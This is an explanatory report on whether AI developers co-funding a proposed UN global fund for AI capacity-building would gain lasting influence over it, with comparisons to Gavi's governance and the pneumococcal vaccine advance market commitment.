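# Would public-private global funds for AI entrench developer influence?

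## What would a global fund for AI be, and who would pay for it?

A global fund is an international pool of money, run by a board or committee, that makes grants to many countries for one purpose. The best-known examples pay for vaccines and for treating infectious diseases. The United Nations has proposed a similar fund for artificial intelligence (AI). It would help poorer countries build AI capacity, meaning the skills, data, computing power, models and public institutions needed to use and govern AI.

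Governments and charitable foundations would provide the core funding. The UN also wants contributions from developers, the companies that build and sell AI models or the cloud computing they run on. Developers would give some cash and some computing credits, software or staff time. They would therefore help to pay for a fund whose recipient countries are also their potential customers, which raises the question of whether co-funding would give them lasting influence over what the fund pays for, what recipient countries come to depend on, and which safety rules spread with the money.

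### Three older institutions

Nobody has yet run a global fund for AI, so most of the evidence has to come from health and farming.

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, founded in 2000, raises money from governments and private donors to help lower-income countries buy vaccines. It gets part of the money early through bonds. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank turns the pledges into bonds. Investors buy the bonds, and the proceeds go to Gavi immediately. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the United Nations' main text on the AI fund, offers these bonds as a model and credits them with nearly doubling Gavi's funding in its first five years.

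The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria (the Global Fund) has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 and works in over 100 countries. Committees in each country design the programmes, and continued payment depends on results. Governments, non-governmental organisations, companies, foundations and people from affected communities have seats on its board.

CGIAR, founded in 1971, is a network of public agricultural research centres that breed crops and study farming for poorer countries, mostly with money from governments and foundations. It is a less close model for an AI fund than the two health funds are, because it pays mainly for research rather than government-run services. It is still a useful comparison because its centres have had to bargain with private companies over technology that the centres did not own.

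### How the proposal took shape

The idea of an AI fund came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023. Its members served in a personal capacity. The body described its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), as a majority consensus and did not expect every member to endorse every point.

The advisory body recommended a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that countries in every region would have some minimum ability to adapt AI models to local needs and join international work on AI. It found no existing fund with the size and mandate for the job. According to a later UN summary of its reasoning, existing UN funds had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI, and did not always pay governments directly. From the start, the advisory body also wanted a pool of in-kind contributions from public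 and private bodies, including companies.

Also in September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity. He replied in July 2025 with the report already mentioned (A/79/966), which lists nonbinding options for the General Assembly to consider.

Governments first acted on a cheaper part of the report. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Kenya held an event at the UN to build on it, and Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya Call for Inclusive AI Capacity-Building at High-Level UNGA Event* (2025) describes their aim as a global network of AI capacity-building centres. Guterres kept pressing for the fund, and at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he called for $3 billion, the top of the range in his report. In the speech, covered in eTrade for all's *From India, Guterres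 calls for $3 billion fund*, he warned that many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age without investment.

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Guterres announced that he would "soon" present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). It is unclear whether he has done so. A UN News report of 23 November, carried by allAfrica (2026), says only that he "has proposed" a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which would be true in either case. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so any unfinished work on the fund will pass to the next Secretary-General.

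The latest step was a summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported beforehand that the organisers planned calls to action and pledges, with no negotiated outcome. Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reported more than 250 delegates, including some from technology companies. The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, the private sector, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which most AI runs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)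 mentions no sum of money and no endorsement of the AI fund by name. The Call therefore supports joint public and private funding in general, but the fund itself remains a proposal.

### The plan in the 2025 report

The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and expects different kinds of money to suit each.

| Tier | Typical position | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
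| 0: AI nascent | No AI strategy, or one without a clear plan; unreliable power and connectivity; few usable data sets | Domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid |
| 1: AI experimenters | Often a national strategy; basic computing in universities or government; pilots in health, education and farming | Domestic revenue, philanthropy and aid |
| 2: AI ready | Mid-scale computing, such as a national data centre; some start-ups | Development banks, patient investors, and mixes of public and private money |
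| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI in public services and business; access to advanced cloud systems | Development banks, patient investors, and mixes of public and private money |
| 4: AI developers | Home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and substantial domestic computing | Private shares and loans |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0, with some help for tier 1. Private investors rarely invest there because the returns are too low for the risk. The goal is what the UN calls a minimum irreducible capacity, meaning a basic level of skills, computing, data and models, as well as a national AI strategy and some part in international cooperation. Many countries are far below it. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

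An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. The UN expects most recipients to be least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states, and 92 member states are in at least one of those categories. If the fund covered all 92 equally, each would receive roughly $11 million to $33 million for the whole period. Each country would receive more if the first group were smaller, but the sums would still be small enough that one developer's gift of computing could make up a large part of a recipient's AI resources.

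A steering committee would guide the fund's operational decisions. Its members would be donors, UN bodies and "other stakeholders", including representatives of the countries that benefit. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and an advisory group would let smaller donors and civil society give their views "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". That phrase, in paragraph 38, is the report's most direct acknowledgement that companies might gain too much influence. However, it appears in the sentence about the panels and the advisory group, so it may not apply to the steering committee. The paragraph doesn't define "undue" or specify whether a company that pays in counts as a donor and could therefore sit on the committee.

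Guterres also recommended that contributions and decisions be publicly visible, and that the fund have a time limit and an exit strategy. The plan is less open about spending, because financial reporting would be "in the aggregate", showing the fund's overall spending.

### What companies would give, and what they would get

The most ambitious idea for raising cash from companies is in paragraph 44. A consortium of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". On a $100 purchase that is between one cent and five cents. The total depends on how many transactions count:

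- To raise $1 billion a year at 0.01 per cent, the consortium would need $10 trillion of transactions a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.0001).
- At 0.05 per cent, it would need $2 trillion ($1 billion ÷ 0.0005).

The fund might need anywhere from $250 million a year, if it spreads $1 billion over four years, to $1.5 billion a year, if it spends $3 billion in two. If the consortium had to cover everything, it would need a base of $500 billion of transactions a year in the easiest case and $15 trillion in the hardest. The UN does not define which transactions are relevant, and counting all online payments would give a very different result from counting only cloud computing and AI services.

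For comparison, the UN points to the airline ticket charge behind Unitaid, a global health agency, which has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. It also points to universal service funds, which extend telephone and internet access. Governments generally make both kinds of payment compulsory. The proposed technology contribution would be a donation, so a company could decline to join or could leave later.

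Several of the other financing options would not need developers' money. Donor governments could back AI bonds modelled on Gavi's, creditor countries could cancel debt in return for spending on AI capacity, and development banks could lend alongside the fund.

Paragraph 57 covers in-kind contributions. Companies would offer their services at a discount or without profit, explicitly in exchange for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A matching mechanism would pair what companies offer, such as computing credits or AI training, with countries that could use it. The mechanism would run alongside the fund and would also be open to countries above tier 1. Developers already run broadly similar programmes on their own.

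An arrangement like this is partly a gift and partly a way of finding customers. Computing credits are normally a tied contribution, meaning the recipient can spend them only on the giver's products. Under the UN's conditions, however, resources would go out at the recipient's request and in line with its national AI strategy. The second condition would at first do little to protect the countries that most need help, because most of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024.

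### Supporters, objections and the case for company money

Guterres is the fund's chief advocate, and the advisory body's recommendation gives it some standing. Government support is easier to document for the network of centres than for the fund. Global Issues reports that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres by July 2026. Nominating a centre is a much smaller commitment than paying into a fund, so this is weak evidence that they will contribute money. Companies have been friendly to the aim. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit by video that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. As allAfrica reports it, his remark was not a promise to contribute to the fund.

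The clearest opposition to the UN's wider role comes from the United States. Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the White House, told a Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A fund that only bought computers and trained staff might escape this objection, but the proposed AI fund would do more. The advisory body wanted it to promote "common templates for interoperable governance", and the UN wants recipient countries to be able to help set international AI standards. American reluctance would also matter because so many of the companies and so much of the computing power are in the United States.

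The United Nations itself raises the worry that new AI funds may compete with each other and duplicate each other's work. In early 2025 an African summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI and related projects. Several of the recent announcements did not specify where the money would come from. The UN replies that coverage is uneven. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

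Public budgets are under pressure, and the UN presents voluntary private money as a way to raise more. Companies also have much of what poorer countries lack, including experienced engineers, whom money alone does not supply. The UN observes that AI capacity is often highest in the private sector. It appeals to companies' self-interest by arguing that regions that gain AI tools "will become new markets for innovation, services and growth", so helping them is an investment rather than charity.

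Guterres has been making this appeal while warning about the same companies. In the New Delhi speech reported by United Nations in India (2026), he said the future of AI could not be left "to the whims of a few billionaires". In Bridgetown he said power was moving from states to a few companies and people. His appeal and his warnings are compatible if the fund can take company resources and still control how it uses them.

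### What would count as entrenched influence

Any donor has some influence, and much of it is harmless or useful. For example, a company that advises a fund on what its computers can do gives the fund information it needs. Influence is entrenched when it gives the donor a say over priorities, purchases or rules that outlasts the contribution and is hard for others to undo. A committee seat that a company loses when its payments end would not count. A company would be much more likely to have entrenched influence if a health ministry had built its records system on the company's donated cloud service and could not move it without losing a year's work.

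Without a global fund, a poor country would probably still buy or accept AI services from some of the same developers, perhaps on worse terms. The fund therefore entrenches their influence only to the extent that it makes that influence greater or harder to undo than it would have been otherwise.

Developer influence could show up in a fund's priorities. Money for data centres helps companies that sell computing, while money for regulators or local-language data sets may bring them little. If company contributions changed the balance of grants, it would be evidence of entrenchment if the change lasted after the contributions stopped.

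It could also take the form of dependence, where a recipient cannot keep a service running or change supplier without a large loss. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked in Bridgetown whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that the buyer's power to stop had to be "a condition of the sale". A government can use such a switch freely only if its services can run without the model or another supplier is ready.

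Developers could also gain influence over safety norms, the rules and accepted practices on testing, approving, monitoring or restricting a product to prevent harm. Guterres told a meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that when countries align on how to test AI systems, "safety travels with the technology", according to the text published by the United Nations. It is not yet clear whose tests they would adopt. A speaker in a United Nations transcript put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at roughly 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The speaker argued that countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks people measure, which benchmarks they accept and which languages they evaluate. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in November 2026 that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many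 languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A country that relied on a developer's own tests could therefore miss failures that its citizens would meet in daily use.

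## How can a company that pays into a fund influence it?

A company can influence a global fund by voting on its decisions, by attaching conditions to its money, or by supplying something the fund would struggle to get elsewhere. It can also gain influence without asking for anything, because the fund's staff know which companies pay into it. These routes overlap, but a rule that blocks one can leave the others open. For example, keeping companies off the board doesn't stop them from gaining influence by donating computing credits.

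### Six routes

A company's most visible route to influence is a seat on the board or committee that approves grants. Shipton (2025), in *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance*, counted the seats on the governing boards of 73 health partnerships. Companies and industry associations held 136 of 1,001 seats, or just under 14 per cent. Firms from high-income countries held 92 of the 112 company seats, and firms from low-income countries held none. At least 21 partnerships had no company on the board, while the boards of 45, including Gavi and the Global Fund, included companies alongside public bodies and non-profit groups.

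Shipton counted seats, not decisions, so the figures don't show how companies used their seats. Two seats may still give companies considerable influence. Suppose an AI fund has a 15-member steering committee that works by consensus, and two of the members are developers. The other 13 want the fund to pay countries' costs of switching cloud suppliers. The developers would lose a vote, but they could delay the proposal for a year by withholding their consent.

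A donor with no seat can steer money by earmarking it, which means requiring the fund to spend it on a purpose the donor picks. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the best-known case. It gets about nine-tenths of its income from voluntary or extra-budgetary funding, almost all of it earmarked, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants*. The Gates Foundation supplied 9.5 per cent of WHO's revenue between 2010 and 2023. Of the $5.5 billion it gave between 2000 and 2024, almost 60 per cent went to polio and 0.7 per cent to strengthening health systems. Less than 1 per cent went to non-communicable diseases, which cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide. *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023) describes a wider concern that earmarking makes WHO's work harder to coordinate and gives a few wealthy donors too much power.

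The Gates Foundation is a charity, so its grants show how earmarking works but offer little evidence about commercial motives. They also don't show that WHO would have spent more on other diseases without the polio money. The paper that reports the Gates figures puts much of the blame on member states, which for four decades had failed to raise their contributions in line with WHO's needs.

A developer might give an AI fund $40 million for AI tutors in schools. If the fund then adds its own staff and cash to make the tutors work, it has less left for training regulators, so the gift also changes how the fund spends money that the developer didn't give.

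In-kind contributions can tie a recipient to the donor's technology without a vote or a written condition. In the earlier example of a health ministry with its records on a donated cloud, staff also learn the donor's tools and write software to fit them. When the free credits run out, the ministry has to pay the donor's price or rebuild the system. This can happen even if the ministry asked for the gift and was free to refuse it. Of the six routes, this one leads most directly to entrenched influence, because switching becomes harder while the gift is in use and stays hard after it ends.

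Companies also influence a fund by giving it expert advice that it can't easily get elsewhere. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection on how industries influence their regulators, Carpenter and Moss (2014) treat expertise and information as one channel of influence. They also discuss "cultural capture", in which officials who deal constantly with an industry start to think like the people in it and can't easily picture another approach. For example, an AI fund might want advisers who have run large computing clusters, and find that most of them work for three developers. Those advisers might recommend a national cluster for every country. Their advice may be sincere and technically sound, but if none of them has worked on small models for cheap phones, the fund may never consider that option.

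A fund can also create a market by buying for many countries at once. Shipton found that 22 of the 73 health partnerships worked on developing products or shaping markets. Suppliers have good reason to care how such a buyer writes its requirements. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries would usually rather have a rule that keeps out rivals than a cash subsidy, which new entrants would share. Industries also seek public support for goods that people use alongside their own, he argued, as airlines did when they backed federal subsidies for airports. For AI developers, data centres and training in AI skills are such goods.

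Suppose an AI fund wants a medical chatbot for 30 countries, and a large developer that pays into the fund helps draft a rule requiring bidders to run data centres on three continents. The rule might make the service more reliable, but it would also exclude a Kenyan start-up with a better Swahili model. The developer could then win a contract worth many times its contribution.

Finally, a donor may influence a fund without doing anything, because staff may avoid anything that could offend it. *Evidence uptake is only part of the process*, an interview study of how WHO makes malaria guidelines, reports that one philanthropic organisation paid for over half of the WHO malaria programme's operating budget, funded key posts, and held regular meetings to review the programme's activities. Interviewees inside and outside WHO said donors had no direct influence on policy decisions, though one described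 ways donors could shape them indirectly. Interviews can't settle whether staff avoid offending donors, since people may not notice their own caution or may not want to admit it.

An evaluator at an AI fund might find that a donor's model gives unsafe medical answers in Haitian Creole, two months before the donor decides whether to renew its support. The evaluator might then label the result preliminary and hold it back for more tests, even though the donor has not asked for anything and may never learn of the delay.

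### Why share of the budget is a poor measure

A donor's share of the fund's budget is an incomplete measure of its influence. A donor that provides a small part of an organisation's total income may pay for most of one programme. The share also doesn't show how easily the fund could manage without the donor. In organisation theory, Scott and Davis explain that the power between two organisations depends on how much they exchange and what alternatives each has.

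A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, takes alternatives into account:

leverage = budget × donor's share × (1 − fraction replaceable)

The fraction replaceable is the part of the contribution that the fund could get elsewhere in time to keep its programmes running. Leverage is then the value of what the fund would lose for good if the donor left. In a fund with a budget of $1 billion:

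- A developer gives computing power worth 5 per cent of the budget, and the fund could replace 10 per cent of it. The developer's leverage is $1 billion × 0.05 × 0.9 = $45 million.
- A cash donor gives 20 per cent of the budget, and the fund could replace 90 per cent of it. The donor's leverage is $1 billion × 0.20 × 0.1 = $20 million.

The developer gives a quarter as much as the other contributor but has more than twice the leverage. They would have equal leverage if the fund could replace 60 per cent of the developer's computing power, so finding a second supplier could reduce the developer's leverage more than accepting a smaller gift would.

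TheorizeIt's *Resource dependency theory* lists three sources of one organisation's power over another: how important a resource is, whether there are alternatives, and how much discretion its holder has over it. The formula accounts for alternatives but treats every dollar as equally important. If $200 million of public services run on the $50 million of donated computing, the fund stands to lose much more than $45 million. The formula also leaves out discretion. A developer can cut off a country's access to an online account, but it can't switch off servers it has given to the country.

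The share of a gift that the fund could replace can also change. Suppose the fund could replace 60 per cent of the computing in the first year but only 10 per cent in the fourth, because ministries have built their systems around it. The developer's leverage would rise from $20 million to $45 million without any increase in its gift. The credits' $50 million price may also overstate their value, because they may cost the developer far less to provide and the fund might have bought the same computing at a discount.

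The formula also measures only one side of the relationship. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* describes how the sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 against treating power as an attribute of a person. A developer that needs the fund to reach new markets may be unwilling to leave, in which case its threat to do so would carry little weight. Finally, leverage concerns only the threat of leaving, so a developer with almost no leverage could still shape the fund's decisions through a committee seat or its advice.

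### What sponsorship does to research

Researchers have studied how company money affects science far more closely than how it affects global funds. The evidence on science covers companies' influence on both the questions researchers ask and the answers they report.

In 2018, Alice Fabbri and colleagues published a scoping review, a broad survey of the existing literature, on how corporate sponsors influence which questions researchers study. They searched three databases for studies in any field up to September 2017 and found 36. Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors and, according to the University of Sydney (2018), found that industry tends to favour research on products, processes and activities that companies can sell. Seven drew on internal company documents, which showed companies using research priorities to support their policy and legal positions. The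 other ten used surveys and interviews with researchers, who were generally aware that sponsors could influence what they study.

For example, an earlier study by Fabbri and colleagues found that 40 per cent of research projects sponsored by the food industry dealt with lack of physical activity and 10 per cent with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*.

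Comparing research topics by sponsor can show that companies pay for research on their own products, unsurprisingly, but not whether their money changes what everyone else studies. The internal documents are stronger evidence because they show what companies were trying to do, although companies whose documents become public may not be typical. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites conflicting studies, some in which commercial ties skewed academic agendas and others in which they did not do so significantly.

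The standard reference on how sponsorship affects research findings is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues. They pooled results from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

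Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies were favourable, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first ratio and low for the second. They had too little evidence to say whether sponsorship affected reports of harm.

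Poor methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were similar to the others on most standard checks and better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment. A fund that checked only the methods of a company's study could therefore miss the bias.

The review covers papers up to early 2015. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tested whether drugs do better in trials funded by their makers simply because companies sponsor trials of better drugs. It compared antidepressant and antipsychotic trials that set the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. With other funding, it did better in one of three trials. Across the whole data set, a drug appeared 49 per cent more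 effective when its own maker was the sponsor.

Oostrom traced most of the effect to publication bias, meaning that trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The effect was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before running them, though other reforms happened at about the same time.

A newer study, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026), examined 500 studies of meat and health. The odds of a conclusion favourable to meat were 16.4 times as high in studies with industry ties. The difference in probability was smaller than that odds ratio may suggest. 75 per cent of industry-funded studies were favourable, against 10 per cent of independently funded ones, so the probability was about seven times as high. The design is weaker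 than Oostrom's because it did not compare studies of the same question, so part of the gap may come from the industry's choice of topics.

An AI fund would mainly pay for services and training, so these numbers don't predict how far developers would shift its grants. They are most relevant to evaluation. If a developer paid for a study of whether its own AI tutor worked, the fund should expect a more favorable result than an independent team would report, and should be especially wary if the developer could decide whether to publish it.

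### When influence becomes capture

The worst outcome is regulatory capture, in which an agency meant to serve the public ends up serving the industry it regulates. The idea owes much to Stigler's 1971 article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. His central claim was that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. A small industry with a lot at stake can follow decisions that most voters don't have the time or resources to track.

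One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where the average rail journey was long, so that trucks threatened the railways less.

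Later economists softened the claim. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman defends Stigler's broader insights but accepts that some rules may do more good than harm, even if they also favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a small company proportionately more than a large one.

Carpenter and Moss object to the way Stigler and his followers reasoned from who gained to who must have been in control. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find them. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which the industry itself intends and brings about. Anyone who alleges it should therefore:

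- set out an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the new federal railway commission, because it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only what Olney expected. They consider the board that once controlled entry to the American airline industry the nearest thing to a fully proven case, yet even there they find the evidence of the industry's own role elusive. They concede that such a strict standard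 may miss some real capture, but think false alarms are more common.

The same tests can apply to a fund, even though it makes grants and does not regulate anyone. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that the laws a legislature passes can serve as a proxy for the public interest, and a fund's founding charter could serve the same purpose. Suppose the charter puts the poorest countries' own priorities first. If data centres rose from 20 to 40 per cent of grants after a developer joined, while countries were asking for the same things as before, that would be evidence of a shift. Minutes or emails in which the developer pressed for data centres would be evidence of intent and action. Outsiders could not detect the shift if the fund published only total spending, as the UN's plan for financial reporting might allow.

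Entrenched influence is broader than capture and doesn't require intent. A ministry that can't afford to leave its donated cloud service is dependent on the developer, whether or not the developer planned it. An evaluator can hold back an awkward result without being told to. A fund that isn't captured could therefore still leave developers with lasting power over its recipients.

### When company influence helps

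Legal scholars have also defended some industry influence. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, contrasts more optimistic work with the views of campaigners around Ralph Nader, who thought industry controlled the US drug regulator. For instance, a developer's advice might save an AI fund from buying chips that would overheat in the planned building. Company research can also be useful because others can use the results at little cost.

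A programme may be worth keeping even if developers' influence makes it worse. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" when it reduces the public benefit of regulation but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation, and "strong" when the public would be better off scrapping the arrangement or replacing it entirely. If developers steered an AI fund's grants somewhat towards computing, but the fund still trained thousands of nurses and civil servants who would otherwise have had no help, the sensible response would be to fix its rules and keep it running.

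The interests of a developer and the fund are most aligned on how to make a chosen system work, but they differ most on whether a country needs the system, whether a cheaper competing system would be good enough, and when to switch it off.

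## Did vaccine makers shape what Gavi buys?

Vaccine makers sell to Gavi and sit on its board. Their influence is easiest to see in the price of the pneumonia vaccine, because two companies received most of a $1.5 billion subsidy for it. It is harder to show that they decided which vaccines Gavi buys, because the Gates Foundation and several donor governments also wanted new vaccines. Gavi might have made the same choices without pressure from companies.

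### Two seats and very little cash

Gavi's board has 28 seats, according to Gavi (2026). Institutions and groups with a stake in its work hold 18, independent individuals hold nine, and the non-voting chief executive holds one. Klabbers (2025), in *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*, lists who holds the 18. Donor governments and recipient governments have five each. WHO, the World Bank, UNICEF, the Gates Foundation, civil society groups and research institutes have one each. Vaccine makers have two, one for companies from industrialised countries and one for companies from developing countries.

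Vaccine makers have 2 of 27 votes, or about 7 per cent. That is roughly half the average company share that Shipton found across health partnerships.

The companies send senior people to Gavi's board. Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2026), a register for the board's July meeting, lists Pfizer's president for emerging markets in the industrialised-country seat and another Pfizer executive as his alternate. An earlier register lists the head of vaccines at the British drug company GSK in the same seat. Pfizer and GSK received most of the pneumonia vaccine subsidy. The manufacturers' other seat also represents suppliers. Under the procedures of the Developing Countries Vaccine Manufacturers Network, DCVMN (2021), a member company can join the group behind the seat if it supplies Gavi's vaccines or is developing ones that Gavi expects to fund.

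Gavi has relaxed its rules on this conflict of interest. In 2011 the board asked the manufacturers to leave the room before it discussed whether to pay for vaccines against more diseases. Klabbers reports that they thought this was unduly harsh, because they could have told the board how long production would take and because other members also had a financial interest in the decision. In later years they could stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. The same rule now covers any organisation that might receive money as a result of a decision, including UN agencies.

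Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) also requires members to declare their own and their close relatives' interests every year. Someone who moves from one organisation on the board to another still counts as tied to the first for 12 months. The manufacturers gave up the seat they had held since 2008 on the smaller Executive Committee, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012).

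These rules keep a company from voting itself a contract, but it can still advise the board. Suppose Pfizer tells the board that a new factory will take four years to build and that the company won't start building without a ten-year order. The board needs to know this, but it is also part of Pfizer's sales pitch, and few people on the board could check it.

Donations give vaccine makers very little power. The Gates Foundation promised $750 million in 1999 to start Gavi and had committed $4.1 billion by June 2022. Klabbers puts all other private contributions, including those from charities such as Comic Relief as well as companies, at about 2 per cent of Gavi's resources.

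Even a small gift can redirect other people's money, though. In 2011 the British government and the Gates Foundation set up a fund of about $110 million to match private donations to Gavi. Unilever, which makes soap, later put €2.9 million into a campaign urging parents to wash their hands with soap and have their children vaccinated, and Gavi matched it. Klabbers observes that Gavi would probably not have paid for the promotional material otherwise. Unilever had in effect decided how Gavi would spend €2.9 million of other donors' money, although the campaign may have been good value, since the extra money doubled the number of parents it could reach.

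### How the pneumonia vaccine deal worked

Pneumococcus, a bacterium that is the main cause of severe pneumonia, was killing about half a million young children a year when donors designed the deal. Since 2000, the drug company Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, had sold a vaccine for infants in the United States that did not cover several strains common in Africa and South-East Asia. New vaccines often took a decade or more to reach poor countries, and donors wanted to shorten the wait.

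They chose an advance market commitment, a donor promise to subsidise purchases of a product that meets set terms, made so that firms will invest in supplying it. The economist Michael Kremer had proposed the idea in 2000, and a working group that he helped to lead published a detailed plan in 2005. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation that Gavi commissioned from a consulting firm, describes how the donors put it into practice:

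1. Six donors pledged $1.5 billion. Italy promised $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each. The World Bank held the money and guaranteed the pledges.
2. Technical experts wrote a minimum specification for the vaccine, including the strains it had to cover. An independent committee checked each product against it.
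3. UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf, invited companies to make offers. Each successful company signed a ten-year contract to supply a certain number of doses a year for no more than $3.50 each.
4. In return, the company received a share of the $1.5 billion that matched its share of the target supply, which was 200 million doses a year. It collected the money as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses, so those doses brought in $7 each.
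5. Gavi paid most of the basic $3.50 price from its general budget. Recipient countries paid about 20 cents.

Gavi gives the example of a company that offers 50 million doses a year. If UNICEF bought every dose for ten years at the highest permitted price, the company would earn:

- **From the subsidy:** 50 million ÷ 200 million × $1.5 billion = $375 million. At $3.50 each, this covers about 107 million doses.
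- **From the basic price:** 500 million doses × $3.50 = $1.75 billion.
- **In total:** $2.125 billion, or an average of $4.25 a dose.

The company could not count on all of this, because the contracts gave UNICEF an option to buy and guaranteed only 6 per cent of their value. Still, the price cap mattered more than the subsidy in this example. Over the planned 2 billion doses, the donors' $1.5 billion would make up less than a fifth of the $8.5 billion bill, and each 50-cent increase in the cap would add $1 billion.

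Gavi would have to find most of that money. In 2006 the planners assumed the long-run price would be low enough for countries to pay it themselves. By 2009 they had raised the cap and cut the countries' share, which left Gavi with an implied bill of $6.6 billion. Dalberg calls these costs a leading cause of Gavi's 2011 funding crisis.

### What the money bought

Supply of the pneumococcal vaccine grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017, according to Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), the final evaluation of the scheme. The evaluators interviewed 71 experts and compared the vaccine's spread with that of three other Gavi-supported vaccines, against Hib (another cause of pneumonia and meningitis), rotavirus and human papillomavirus. Countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine faster than the other three, and it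 probably reached more children and saved more lives as a result.

The evaluators acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Pneumonia kills so many children that countries might have wanted the vaccine without the subsidy scheme, and few national decision-makers knew much about the scheme. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million to expand production, but they had planned at least part of this before the scheme began. GSK seems to have started planning a large factory in Singapore before anyone was discussing the subsidy.

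The scheme did less to promote research and competition. The evaluators found no evidence that it sped up the development of new vaccines. Gavi-supported countries make up only about 10 per cent of the world market by value, so they may have had little effect on companies' research plans. GSK and Pfizer did develop four-dose vials during the scheme, which helped raise supply and lower the cost per dose. Gavi's summary of the findings calls the scheme "relatively ineffective at driving price competition", probably because a third supplier arrived late and because of how the subsidy worked.

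That supplier was the Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine reached the market five years later than planned. By then, Pfizer and GSK had received $1.238 billion of the $1.5 billion (82 per cent) and Serum had received $75 million (5 per cent), according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity. Serum's executive director, who had attended almost every meeting since the beginning, said he had expected "maybe a few crumbs".

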